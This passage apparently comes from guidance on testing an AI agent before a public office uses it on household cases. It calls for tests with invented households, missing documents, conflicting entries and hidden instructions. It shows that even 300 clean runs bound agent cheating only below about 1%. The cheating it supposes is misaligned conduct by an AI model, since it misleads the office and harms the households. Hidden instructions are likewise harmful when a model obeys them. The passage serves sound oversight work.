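The office has to run its own tests, using invented households and the same registers, deadlines and permissions the agent will have in real use. The tests should include missing documents, conflicting entries and hidden instructions. If an agent cheats in none of 300 independent runs, the office can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, which would still allow up to 2,000 cases of cheating in a caseload of 200,000 a year. Ruling out more than 20 cases a year with the same confidence would take about 30,000 runs without cheating. Even then, the result would apply only to the version the office tested and to situations like those in the test.
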